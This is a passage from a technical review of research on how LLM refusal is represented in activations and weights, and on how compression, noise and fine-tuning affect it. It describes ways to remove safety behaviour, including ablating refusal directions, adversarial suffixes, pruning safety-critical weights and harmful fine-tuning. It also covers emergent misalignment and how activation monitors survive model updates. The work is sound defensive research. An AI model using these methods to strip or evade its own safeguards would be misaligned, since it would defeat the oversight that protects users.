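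Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found closer agreement between the two refusal directions using matched prompts. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and format: one that the model should refuse for lack of knowledge, one that it should refuse for safety, and an answerable version of each. The two directions had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. These cosines may be higher because matching removes differences in topic.

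Each direction had a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on the line midway between them. These values don't show that the directions are nearly identical, because they follow directly from the cosine and even two perpendicular directions would score 0.71. The remainder, 0.32 to 0.39 in length, is specific to the type of refusal.

The overlap was also asymmetric, so a high cosine between two directions doesn't make them interchangeable. A classifier trained to tell safety refusals from their controls recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%.

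### Cones and independent directions

*The Geometry of Refusal* found its cones, in which every direction controls refusal, by searching for directions by their effect on the model's replies instead of computing them from prompt averages. A cone of dimension N consists of all combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with n = N and no λ below zero

where the vectors b have length one and are perpendicular to each other. All the tested models had such cones of up to five dimensions, though directions sampled from the larger cones worked less reliably. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models supported larger cones, perhaps because their residual streams are wider: 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model against 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one.

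Five perpendicular directions need not be five separate mechanisms. Suppose that r and v are perpendicular. Ablating v then leaves the component of an activation x along r unchanged, but only at that point in the model. If a later layer multiplies the activation by a matrix M, the component along r after the ablation is

rᵀM(x − v(vᵀx)) = rᵀMx − (rᵀMv)(vᵀx)

The last term vanishes for every x only if rᵀMv = 0, meaning that M carries nothing from v to r. The study observed this kind of leakage between the difference in means and a refusal direction perpendicular to it. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

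It then imposed a stricter condition, that ablating one direction must not change how strongly the other appears at any layer. Several directions met this condition and still affected refusal much more than random ones, although each new direction had less effect than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several directions at once had a cumulative effect. Removing four or more raised the attack success rate above that from removing the difference-in-means direction, though each further direction added less.

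A search like this could turn up directions that the model never uses on real prompts. As a check, the study optimised text suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes did so and broke refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction. Prompts can therefore affect activations along at least this direction. However, the search selects directions for their effect on replies and does not require them to stand out in the activations, so PCA might miss some of them even without added noise.

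### The weights that refusal needs

Researchers have also looked for refusal in the weights. The best-known early study, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), examined the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models. The team scored individual weights, and directions in each matrix's output, by how much they mattered for refusing harmful requests and for ordinary tasks.

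Only about 3% of the weights, or 2.5% of the ranks, mattered for safety but little for ordinary tasks. Removing them raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%. One low-rank change to the 7-billion-parameter model raised the rate to 71% under normal use and to 91% and 97% under two kinds of attack, while average accuracy on six standard tasks stayed at 58%.

When the team removed the parts most important for safety without regard to ordinary tasks, accuracy dropped to about 35%. Removing only the top-ranked direction out of 4,096 in each matrix lowered it to 38%. The model therefore also needs the strongest direction in its refusals for other work. The attack success rate means little for models this badly damaged, because the test counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, including gibberish.

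The 2.5% figure corresponds to up to 100 directions in every matrix, compared with one or a few in the activation studies. These "ranks" are the leading directions of a matrix's output on a particular set of refusals, and a different set of prompts would give different ones. The figure therefore does not measure how many singular values of an alignment update rise above the bulk.

To test whether refusal survives fine-tuning when the weights most important for safety are preserved, Wei and colleagues also froze those weights and then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary instructions. The table shows the resulting attack success rates.

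| Share of weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

After fine-tuning on 50 examples with half of the weights frozen, refusal failed as often as it did with no weights frozen. Freezing preserved everything the method had identified as safety-critical, so recovery in the sense used earlier was guaranteed, but the model still stopped refusing. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning builds new pathways around the old mechanism.

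### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) build on this work and make the stronger claim that safety occupies a low-rank subspace that is separate from general ability and stays stable during fine-tuning. They construct the subspace from an aligned model's internal activity while it refuses harmful requests. To repair a fine-tuned model, they take the weight difference between an aligned model and one that has lost its refusals, keep only the part inside the subspace, and add it to the fine-tuned model's weights.

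Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to sort questions by topic, on data that included some harmful examples, left it refusing 4%, 49% and 12% of the requests in three harmful test sets. After the repair, it refused 99% to 100%, and its accuracy on the sorting task was 64%, compared with 63% before. An earlier method that adds the difference without using this subspace cut accuracy to 25% and restored fewer refusals. The projection therefore filters out much of what damages ordinary performance.

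Zhou and colleagues infer from the restored refusals that the safety subspace is stable, but they don't report how much the subspaces before and after fine-tuning overlap. The restored refusals show that pushing the model in these directions makes it refuse again. The model's own safety directions could still have moved during fine-tuning, or stopped affecting its replies.

"Low-rank" also understates the rank of the signal. At a typical setting, the share of ranks kept in two matrices of the same layer differed by more than 30 percentage points, so one of them kept more than 30% of its ranks. The spiked model with a small, fixed number of spikes does not describe a signal of such high rank.

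In *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion after studying five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they used the leading directions of the weight difference between the base and aligned versions as the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics or on harmful replies and split each update into the parts inside and outside that subspace.

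For both kinds of update, the share of energy inside the subspace grew in proportion to the subspace's size, just as for a random subspace. But updates restricted to the leading directions had a larger effect than equally large updates restricted to random directions. They improved the model's mathematics more after useful training and made its replies more harmful after harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are simply directions in which the model is easy to change.

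A defence could still work if projecting out some directions removed more harm than skill. The team tested this with a training set that was 20% harmful. The table, calculated from the published scores, compares the shares of the gain in mathematics and the rise in harmfulness that remained with half of the directions projected out.

| Model | Gain in mathematics that remained | Rise in harmfulness that remained |
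|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 45% |

The smallest model kept a larger share of its skill than of its harmfulness, and the largest did the reverse, so the effect is not consistently selective. The percentages are rough, especially for the largest model, whose total gain was only seven points.

The dominant subspaces of the harmful and useful updates overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment update. Similarly, activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with activations from mathematics prompts.

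This last result does not rule out a refusal direction. Suppose harmful prompts sit at +1 along some direction and harmless ones at −1. The direction is then prominent in both groups and their subspaces overlap completely, but the sign alone separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues' difference in means detects this separation, which a comparison of subspaces misses.

The two papers also test different subspaces. Alignment training teaches a model to follow instructions as well as to refuse, so its leading weight directions unsurprisingly serve both purposes. Zhou and colleagues start from refusals, which gives them a better chance of finding a subspace specific to refusal. Together, the results support the idea that a targeted change can restore refusal with little downside, but they give no good reason to think that safety is stored in a block of weights that fine-tuning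 doesn't change.

### Adapters and full training

A safety update's overlap with the original weights depends on the training method. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained chat models to refuse jailbreaks, either with LoRA adapters or by updating all the weights. They compared the eight leading input directions of each update with the eight leading input directions of the original matrix and recorded the largest cosine. In the matrices with the greatest overlap, this cosine was typically below 0.1 for adapters and generally above 0.4 for full training.

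A value below 0.1 is close to what chance would produce. At width 4,096, two random directions have a typical cosine of 1/64, or 0.016. With random directions, the largest of the 64 cosines in one comparison would be about 0.04, and the largest over 200 matrices about 0.06. The adapters therefore learned to refuse along directions nearly unrelated to the dominant ones in the original weights.

This matters for the BBP threshold because the standard formulas assume a signal placed at random relative to the noise. If we treat the pretrained weights as the noise, adapters fit that assumption better than full training does. This is consistent with Xie and Alanwar's tests, in which updates aligned with the leading pretrained directions never produced a new outlier. But the comparison covers only eight directions on each side, and the real adapters in their study still produced outliers earlier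 than the random formula predicted.

Both methods taught the models to refuse, at very different cost when the training data contained only safety examples.

| Model and training | Jailbreak success rate | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.1% | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full training | 0.1% | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, adapter | 7.8% | 69.5 | 70.2 |
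| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.3% | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full training | 0.1% | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adapter | 0.5% | 53.5 | 45.6 |

Llama's knowledge score probably collapsed because the model refused too often, as Mou and colleagues saw the fully trained models often decline harmless questions. The adapters did less damage even though their updates were larger than those of full training in most layers, so update size alone does not explain the difference. Adapters for finance and programming overlapped more with the original weights and did more harm to general performance. This is consistent with the team's explanation that low overlap protects existing abilities, but does not prove it.

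### Concentrated or spread out

In reasoning models, full safety training also spreads its changes over many directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, measured stable ranks of roughly 40 to 100 for the updates in most layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, so the top direction holds only 1% to 2.5% of an update's energy. A rank-one adapter in each feed-forward matrix reached a comparable level of safety and kept more of the model's reasoning ability, which shows that refusal does not require dozens of directions per matrix.

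Spreading a refusal signal of fixed total strength over more directions weakens each one. Suppose the signal has total strength β and its energy, β², is split evenly over r pairs of input and output directions. Each pair then has energy β²/r and strength β/√r. As in the critical-rank formula, PCA no longer detects the signal once β/√r falls to the threshold.

Suppose that a harmful prompt activates all r input directions equally and a later layer reads all r output directions equally. For an input of length one, each pair contributes β/r^(3/2) to the reading, and the total is β/√r. Removing one pair leaves

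β(r − 1)/r^(3/2)

The table applies this to a square matrix with β equal to eight times the threshold. The overlap is with the span of the r directions.

| Number of directions r | Strength of each relative to the threshold | Overlap found by PCA | Signal read by the later layer | Signal after losing one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 0.98 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 4.6 | 0.95 | 58% | 38% |
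| 16 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 25% | 23% |
| 49 | 1.1 | 0.23 | 14% | 14% |
| 64 | 1.0 | 0 | 12.5% | 12.3% |

When the signal lies in a single direction, PCA recovers it easily and one ablation removes all of it. Spreading the same energy over 64 directions hides them from PCA, and ablating one then has little effect, but the signal that gets through is also weaker, so more directions are not automatically safer. If an attacker can remove k directions, the remaining signal is largest at r = 3k, or r = 3 when the attacker can remove only one.

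A model could give each of the r directions the original strength β, which takes r times the energy. The directions then come no closer to the threshold, and removing one loses only 1/r of the signal. The trade-off is therefore strict only when training limits the size of the update. The trade-off also changes if each kind of request uses its own direction, because removing one direction then ends refusal only for that kind, somewhat as the single-category ablations did.

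In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's linear model, an adapter whose rank exceeds what the safety task needs by Δ harms an existing ability by at most about Δ divided by that ability's stable rank. Five unnecessary directions could therefore remove up to a third of an ability with a stable rank of 15.5, but only about 4% of one with a stable rank of 118.5. They suggest that reasoning has a high stable rank. As they had predicted, adapters gave a poor balance between safety and usefulness on a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model, whose main skill is following instructions. That model was also much smaller than the reasoning models, so size may be part of the reason.

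Developers can also strengthen the refusal direction. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) introduced rank-one safety injection (ROSI) in *Turning the Spell Around*. ROSI pushes activations towards refusal by making a permanent rank-one change to every matrix that writes to the residual stream. It needs no further training and is in effect abliteration in reverse. They report that refusal rates rose consistently while many models of different designs kept their usefulness.

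ROSI also restored refusals in "uncensored" models by amplifying safety directions that could still be recovered from these models even though the refusal behaviour was gone. By the arithmetic above, strengthening one direction lifts it further above the noise but also makes more of the refusal signal depend on it. Steering in Joad and colleagues' tests raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, so a higher refusal rate is an improvement only if the model still answers ordinary requests.

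### Emergent misalignment

There is evidence that emergent misalignment, like refusal, has low-rank structure. It occurs when training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Training a rank-one adapter is enough to cause it.

In the case Gupta cites, the adapter's direction and the activation direction that controls the behaviour have a cosine of 0.04, about 2.5 times the typical value for random directions at width 4,096. The squared cosine is 0.0016, so ablating the activation direction removes only 0.16% of the energy in the adapter's output. Ablation still removed most of the misalignment, so the effect must come from later layers, which turn the adapter's output into a different direction, as the term rᵀMv allows.

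## Telling a moved refusal direction from a noisy estimate of it

Researchers can check whether compression moves the refusal direction by computing it again in the compressed model and measuring the cosine between the old and new directions. But both are estimates from a limited sample of prompts, and two samples give slightly different directions even in the same model.

### Refusal directions in compressed Llama models

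In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) made this comparison for the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They quantized each model with LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method, and with AWQ, which uses activations to identify the most important weights. They also pruned the models by setting half of their weights to zero, using two methods. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda selects weights based on both their size and the size of their inputs on a set of sample texts.

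For each compressed model, they repeated the procedure of Arditi and colleagues, taking candidate directions from every layer and from several of the tokens that follow the instruction. The source position is the layer and token of the selected direction.

| Model | Cosine with original direction | Source position | Success rate, plain requests | Success rate, adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
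| Llama-2, original | | | 16% | 9% |
| Llama-2, LLM.int8() | 0.996 | same | not reported | not reported |
| Llama-2, AWQ | 0.996 | same | not reported | not reported |
| Llama-2, Wanda with harmful requests | 0.351 | changed | 17% | 13% |
| Llama-2, Wanda with ordinary requests | 0.539 | changed | 17% | 24% |
| Llama-2, magnitude pruning | 0.337 | changed | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-3, original | | | 1% | 1% |
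| Llama-3, LLM.int8() | 0.990 | same | not reported | not reported |
| Llama-3, AWQ | 0.994 | same | not reported | not reported |
| Llama-3, Wanda with harmful requests | 0.732 | changed | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3, Wanda with ordinary requests | 0.902 | same | 4% | 13% |

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantized models stay safer than pruned ones because they keep the original refusal direction. But they measured attack success only in the original and pruned models, and took the safety of quantized models from earlier research. Among the pruned models, the cosine predicts behaviour poorly. Two versions of Llama-2 have cosines of about 0.35 and 0.34, but one fulfils 17% of plain requests and the other 60%. In Llama-3, the version with the higher cosine is less safe.

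The low cosines for Llama-2 are also hard to interpret, because in all three pruned versions the new direction comes from a different token than the original. Directions at two tokens can differ even within one model. If two candidate directions perform almost equally well, a small change in the weights can change which one is selected without moving either of them much.

### The noise floor

Varshney objects that even a cosine of 0.996 doesn't show near-perfect preservation unless we know how closely two estimates of the same direction would agree. Varshney calls this level of agreement the noise floor and derives it as follows.

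Take n harmful and n harmless prompts, and split each class into two random halves. Let d be the width of the activations, σ the standard deviation of each coordinate within a class, and δ the length of the true difference r between the class means. The separation of the classes is ρ = δ/σ. The mean of n/2 activations has variance 2σ²/n in each coordinate, so a difference of two such means has variance 4σ²/n. The halves therefore give the estimates r + e₁ and r + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent errors. On average,

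(r + e₁)ᵀ(r + e₂) = δ²

|r + e₁|² = |r + e₂|² = δ² + 4dσ²/n

Dividing the first line by the second gives the expected cosine:

cosine ≈ 1/(1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

With 512 prompts per class and a width of 4,096, for example, ρ = 3 gives a cosine of only 0.22, while ρ = 30 gives 0.97. The formula matched Varshney's simulations to within 0.0015.

Varshney measured ρ in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has a width of 1,536, using 256 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 256 harmless ones from Alpaca. Across six layers, ρ was between 33 and 61, and the floor was between 0.978 and 0.994. The cosines between real half-samples differed from the formula by at most 0.0008. ρ is this large because it combines the differences in all 1,536 coordinates. In a typical coordinate, the class means are 0.84 to 1.56 standard deviations apart.

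Measurements by Joad and colleagues in Gemma-2-9B support this range. Directions computed from random sets of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts had an average cosine of 0.96 with a direction computed from almost 20,000 prompts. By the same reasoning, this cosine implies that the classes are about 0.86 standard deviations apart per coordinate.

Chhabra and Khalili describe using 128 training prompts per class, which is enough for a rough estimate of the floor, although Varshney argues that nobody can interpret their published cosine of 0.996 because they did not report n. For Llama-2, with a width of 4,096, the floor is 0.967 if ρ is 61.3, the highest value in Qwen, and 0.987 if the separation per coordinate is the same as in Qwen. The published cosine is above both. If Llama-2 separates the classes about as well as Qwen does, quantization changed the estimated direction less than switching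 to the other half of the prompts would have.

### Rotation at 4 bits, none detected at 8

Varshney then tested quantization directly by computing the refusal direction at layer 16 of Qwen, using 89 prompts per class, in the original model and in two copies with rounded weights.

| | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding error relative to the weights | 0.006 | 0.107 |
| Cosine with the original direction | 0.9999 | 0.9647 |
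| Cosine between half-samples within the quantized copy | 0.9827 | 0.9803 |
| Verdict | no movement detected | rotation |

We have to compare against the quantized copy's noise floor because quantization can make the estimate noisier without moving the true direction. Suppose quantization changes the activation on prompt x from h(x) to h(x) + D(x). Any part of D that is the same for all prompts cancels when we subtract the class means. If D differs on average between harmful and harmless prompts, the true difference in means changes, and it rotates unless the change lies along r. But D also varies from prompt to prompt within each class, which adds error to the estimate. If we used the original model's noise floor, we could mistake this added error for a rotation.

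The floor at 4 bits was only slightly lower than the original model's 0.9825. Under Varshney's rule, a change counts as a rotation if the cosine is more than two standard deviations below the copy's own floor. The standard deviation over random splits was 0.0052, which put the cutoff at 0.9699. The measured cosine was 0.9647, so this change counts as a rotation.

The rule makes false alarms unlikely because the floor comes from half-samples, while the directions in the main comparison each used all 89 prompts per class. Those directions also used the same prompts, so they share much of their sampling error. Even if their errors were unrelated, two estimates of the same direction from 89 prompts per class would have an expected cosine of about 0.991.

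At 8 bits, Varshney claims only that the test detected no movement, because the rule misses any rotation that lowers the cosine by less than 0.0104 from the floor. This seems overcautious. The two estimates come from the same prompts and are less than 1° apart, so a large rotation could go unnoticed only if estimation error cancelled it almost exactly.

The rotation at 4 bits is real but small. A cosine of 0.9647 means an angle of 15° and an overlap of 0.93, so ablating the original direction would still remove 93% of the new direction's squared length. In a separate test with 45,000 replies, Varshney found that ablation greatly reduced refusal at every precision tested. The exact rates are unpublished because nobody has checked the phrase-matching classifier against human judgement.

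### Different prompts change the direction more

The noise floor measures how much the direction varies when researchers draw new prompts from the same source. Prompts from another source can give a very different direction. Joad and colleagues found that directions from separate sets of 32 prompts per class within one refusal category had cosines of 0.956 to 0.990. But the direction from their large training pool had a cosine of only about 0.70 with one from XSTest, a test set that includes harmless prompts resembling harmful ones. The angle between those two directions is about 46°, three times the rotation Varshney found after 4-bit quantization.

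*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports an even larger gap for directions meant to capture whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël presented the same tasks with different wordings that described either a test or ordinary use. Directions estimated from two halves of the tasks with the same wording had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37.

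The separation ρ also depends on the prompts, since it reflects every difference between the two datasets, including topic and style. Varshney's first run accidentally included harmless prompts with missing text, such as a request to summarise a passage that wasn't there. Fixing this lowered ρ from 40.9 to 34.3 at layer 4 and raised it from 60.1 to 61.3 at layer 16. Comparing an original model with a compressed one is therefore informative only if both directions come from the same prompts.

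### How far the direction is from the BBP threshold

The same data can tell us how much noise would hide the refusal direction from PCA. Put equal numbers of harmful and harmless activations into one dataset and discard the labels. Measured from the overall mean, the harmful class is centred at r/2 and the harmless class at −r/2. This raises the variance along r from σ² to σ² + δ²/4. If we divide by σ², the variance along the spike is

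ℓ = 1 + ρ²/4

The threshold for ℓ − 1 is again √γ, where γ is now the width d divided by the total number of prompts. According to *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026), this also holds when there are more coordinates than samples.

For Qwen at layer 16, ρ is 61.3, so the spike ρ²/4 is about 940. With 512 prompts and a width of 1,536, γ is 3 and the threshold is 1.73, which makes the spike 543 times the threshold. The spike falls with the square of the spread within each class, so that spread would have to grow by a factor of √543, or about 23, before PCA could no longer detect the direction. At the layer with the lowest ρ, the factor is still about 12.

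The labels make little difference until the noise approaches this level. With labels, the difference in means has an overlap with the true direction of

1/(1 + γ/s), where s = ρ²/4

and PCA has the same overlap multiplied by 1 − γ/s². The table shows both for Qwen at layer 16 with 512 prompts.

| Spread relative to the measured one | Spike s | Overlap with labels | Overlap from PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
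| 1 | 940 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 38 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 23.3 | 1.73 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 30 | 1.04 | 0.26 | 0 |

Only PCA, which doesn't use labels, has a threshold. Lelarge and Miolane (2019) studied the same two-class model in *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting*. They found that classification with labelled data gets worse smoothly as the noise grows, while classification without labels does no better than chance until the signal passes the BBP threshold. An estimate made with labels would therefore still be usable, though poor, even at 23 times the spread.

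Quantization has a much smaller effect. The floors Varshney measured imply that 4-bit rounding raised the spread relative to the separation by only about 6%. So if a 4-bit copy of this model refuses less often, it is not because noise has hidden the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

### Real activations are not isotropic

The calculation assumes isotropic noise, meaning activations within a class vary equally and independently in every direction, but real activations don't. The close match between Varshney's formula and the real half-samples doesn't test this assumption, because the floor depends mainly on the total variance and little on how that variance is spread across directions.

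The variation in the cosine between halves across random splits does depend on the distribution. Its standard deviation was 0.0006 in Varshney's isotropic simulation and 0.0052 in the real model. We would expect the larger value if the variance within each class were divided evenly among only about 25 directions. Each direction would then have a variance of about 61σ², far above σ² but well below the 940σ² that the refusal direction adds.

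A more extreme concentration of variance could reverse the order. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that a single axis accounts for at least 90% of the variance in the middle layer of the same Qwen model. If that were true within each class here, the axis would have a variance of about 1,380σ², more than the refusal direction adds, and PCA would rank it first. But the 90% figure comes from words in ordinary text, where a few coordinates take very large values, and it may not apply to the tokens at which researchers measure refusal. Arditi and colleagues reported in their preview post that the leading direction separated harmful from harmless prompts.

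Whitening, or evening out the noise, can reduce this problem. Leeb and Romanov (2018) proved in *Optimal spectral shrinkage and PCA with heteroscedastic noise* that whitening improves PCA for generic signals. It requires an estimate of the noise, which researchers with labelled prompts can get from the variation within each class. The factor of 23 suggests that the direction is far from the threshold for evenly spread noise, but much less noise could hide it from ordinary PCA if the noise were concentrated in a few directions.

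### Shifted and attenuated signals

As in the earlier toy model, refusal can fail even if the direction stays the same. Suppose a later layer triggers refusal whenever a prompt's score, its component along the direction, exceeds 6. Harmful prompts average 10 and harmless ones 2, both with a standard deviation of 2. Quantization might subtract 5 from every score (a shift, or shared offset), or halve the class averages without changing the variation around them (attenuation).

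| Change | Harmful average | Harmless average | Cosine with original direction | AUROC | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.998 | 98% |
| Shift | 5 | −3 | 1 | 0.998 | 31% |
| Attenuation | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 31% |

Neither a shift nor attenuation changes the cosine, because a shift cancels in the difference between the class means and attenuation shortens that difference without changing its direction. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. It depends only on the ranking of the scores, so subtracting the same number from all of them doesn't change it. Attenuation lowers AUROC here because the classes move closer together while their spread stays the same. If the spread shrank by the same factor as the distance between the classes, AUROC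 would not change.

The two failures need different repairs. After the shift, lowering the cutoff from 6 to 1 restores the original refusals exactly. After attenuation, the best cutoff is 3, at which the model refuses 84% of harmful prompts but also 16% of harmless ones, up from 2% originally.

Varshney showed the difference with simulated data. A large shift left AUROC at 0.804 but cut accuracy at the old cutoff from 74% to 55%. Refitting only the cutoff closed 91% of the gap to a fully retrained classifier. When the signal fell to 0.6 and 0.3 of its original strength, AUROC dropped to 0.76 and 0.67, and refitting the cutoff closed only 17% and 37% of the gap.

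To tell attenuation from a shift, Varshney recommends plotting each prompt's score in the quantized model against its original score and fitting a line, m′ ≈ c·m + b. Attenuation changes the slope c, and a shift changes the intercept b. An average is less informative. In the 4-bit copy of Qwen, the average size of the component along the refusal direction was 7% smaller than in the original, which could result from either a shift or attenuation.

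This limits what we can learn from the stability of probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for harmful content, private information and similar categories on two chat models, then applied them unchanged to modified copies. In 840 tests on quantized copies, the median AUROC loss was 0.002 to 0.006, depending on the type of quantizer. Quantization therefore barely changed the ranking of prompts, but the scores may still have shifted.

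Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters did more damage. The median loss was 0.037, and 43% of the tests lost at least 0.05. In a sample of 42 cases, new probes trained on the changed activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The information was still in the activations, but the old probes used the wrong direction. The probe that separated unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them was the most stable of the four types, even though one of the adapters had been trained on refusal and safety.

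## What random noise in weights and activations does to safety behaviour

Several teams have added Gaussian noise to chat models' weights or activations and recorded how often the models still refuse. The noise is independent of the chat model, as the spiked matrix model assumes, so these experiments are the most direct test of whether refusal has a noise threshold. They also show whether general ability fails at the same noise level.

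### Expected shapes

The BBP threshold and the margin model predict different curves. In a square matrix, let ε be the noise level and ε* the level at which the spike falls to the threshold. Since θ = ε*/ε, the overlap is

1 − 1/θ² = 1 − (ε/ε*)²

Recovery therefore starts to fall as soon as noise is added and declines continuously to zero at ε*, where the curve has a kink but no jump.

The margin model uses the bunched margins from the earlier example, with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5. Scaling up a single draw of the noise matrix gives all prompts the same offset, which grows with the noise. Drawing new noise for each prompt, or averaging over many draws, makes the offsets vary in size and sign. In the table, a noise level of 1 means ε = ε* for the overlap and a typical offset of 4 for the refusal rates.

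| Noise level | Overlap | Refusal rate, one draw that favours compliance | Refusal rate, new draw for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 100% | 97% |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 98% | 91% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 1.25 | 0 | 2% | 79% |

The steepest curve in the table comes from margins, not from the recovery threshold.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, introduced the term "safety basin" for the region around a model's weights in which random changes leave its refusals intact. They drew a random direction d covering all the weights and rescaled the part in each layer i to the norm of that layer's weights θᵢ:

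d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖)·‖θᵢ‖

They then tested models with weights θ + αd̂, so α is the relative error in every layer. They varied α from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps. At each step, they gave the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench and counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

The chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B kept refusing in a basin around α = 0. Outside it, refusal collapsed, and Peng and colleagues compare the drop to a step function. The width and depth of the basin varied between models.

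The flat region shows that refusal does not simply follow the overlap, which would fall from the start. Refusal might need only a small overlap, but then the margin would determine the α at which it fails. A gradual drop could also look like a cliff on a graph if α is tested in steps of 0.05. The closely grouped margins in the table could produce refusal rates of 98%, 50% and 2% at α = 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25.

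Sample replies from Llama-2-7B along one direction show roughly where its basin ends. At α = −0.25, the model fluently explained how to create a virus and solved a simple arithmetic problem. At α = +0.25, it refused the request about viruses but wrongly said that the arithmetic problem was unclear. At both −0.5 and +0.5 it wrote nonsense. Its perplexity on ordinary prompts stayed low until |α| exceeded about 0.4, so the model can stop refusing harmful requests well before it loses fluency.

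Reversing the sign of the noise reverses a shared offset but leaves attenuation and the BBP threshold unchanged. The difference between −0.25 and +0.25 therefore fits an offset better than a recovery threshold, although it comes from only one request.

Peng and colleagues also found that the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, affects the basin. They score a basin by the average share of harmful requests that the perturbed models did not fulfil. Removing the default system prompt lowered the score from 74 to 21 for an early version of Mistral-7B, but only from 77 to 74 for Vicuna-7B. The prompt can change a margin but not a recovery threshold in the weights. However, the score also falls if the unperturbed model complies more often, so it doesn't measure tolerance to noise alone.

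Noise made the models more resistant to some jailbreaks. Of six prompts that others had optimised against Llama-2-7B, four worked on the original model, and some slightly perturbed copies resisted those four much better. We would expect this if the jailbreaks had pushed the margin only just below zero, where a small change can restore the refusal.

### How scoring affects the shape

Peng and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that accuracy changed gradually. They concluded that the basin shape was specific to safety. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, also found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They attribute the disagreement to scoring. They counted correct or safe replies, and say the earlier ability tests used the likelihood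 the model assigned to answers. When they ran a likelihood-based test on Qwen2.5-7B, the curve was smooth too.

A margin model predicts both results. Noise changes the language model's scores continuously, but a reply changes only when a competing option scores higher than the original. The same language model's results can therefore change smoothly with noise on one test, but stay flat and then drop sharply on another.

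Chen and colleagues added noise with the same standard deviation σ to every weight, without scaling it to the layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed at exactly 1 up to σ = 0.001. Mathematics and general knowledge held their original scores of 0.84 and 0.76 up to 0.0015. The coding score fell as follows:

| σ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
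| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

This curve bends sharply but is not a step. To compare it with the earlier experiments, we need to know the size of the weights. For example, if a matrix's weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, then σ = 0.003 is a relative error of 0.15.

Safety did not always fail first. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, safety withstood about as much noise as general knowledge, while coding failed at lower noise levels. In an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, the safety basin was much narrower than the general-knowledge basin. The order in which abilities fail is more reliable than the exact noise levels, because the published values of σ are hard to reconcile. In one test, more than 90% of random directions were inside the safety basin at σ = 0.01, but the coding score had already reached zero at 0.006, and another part of the paper gives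 the basin's size as 0.003.

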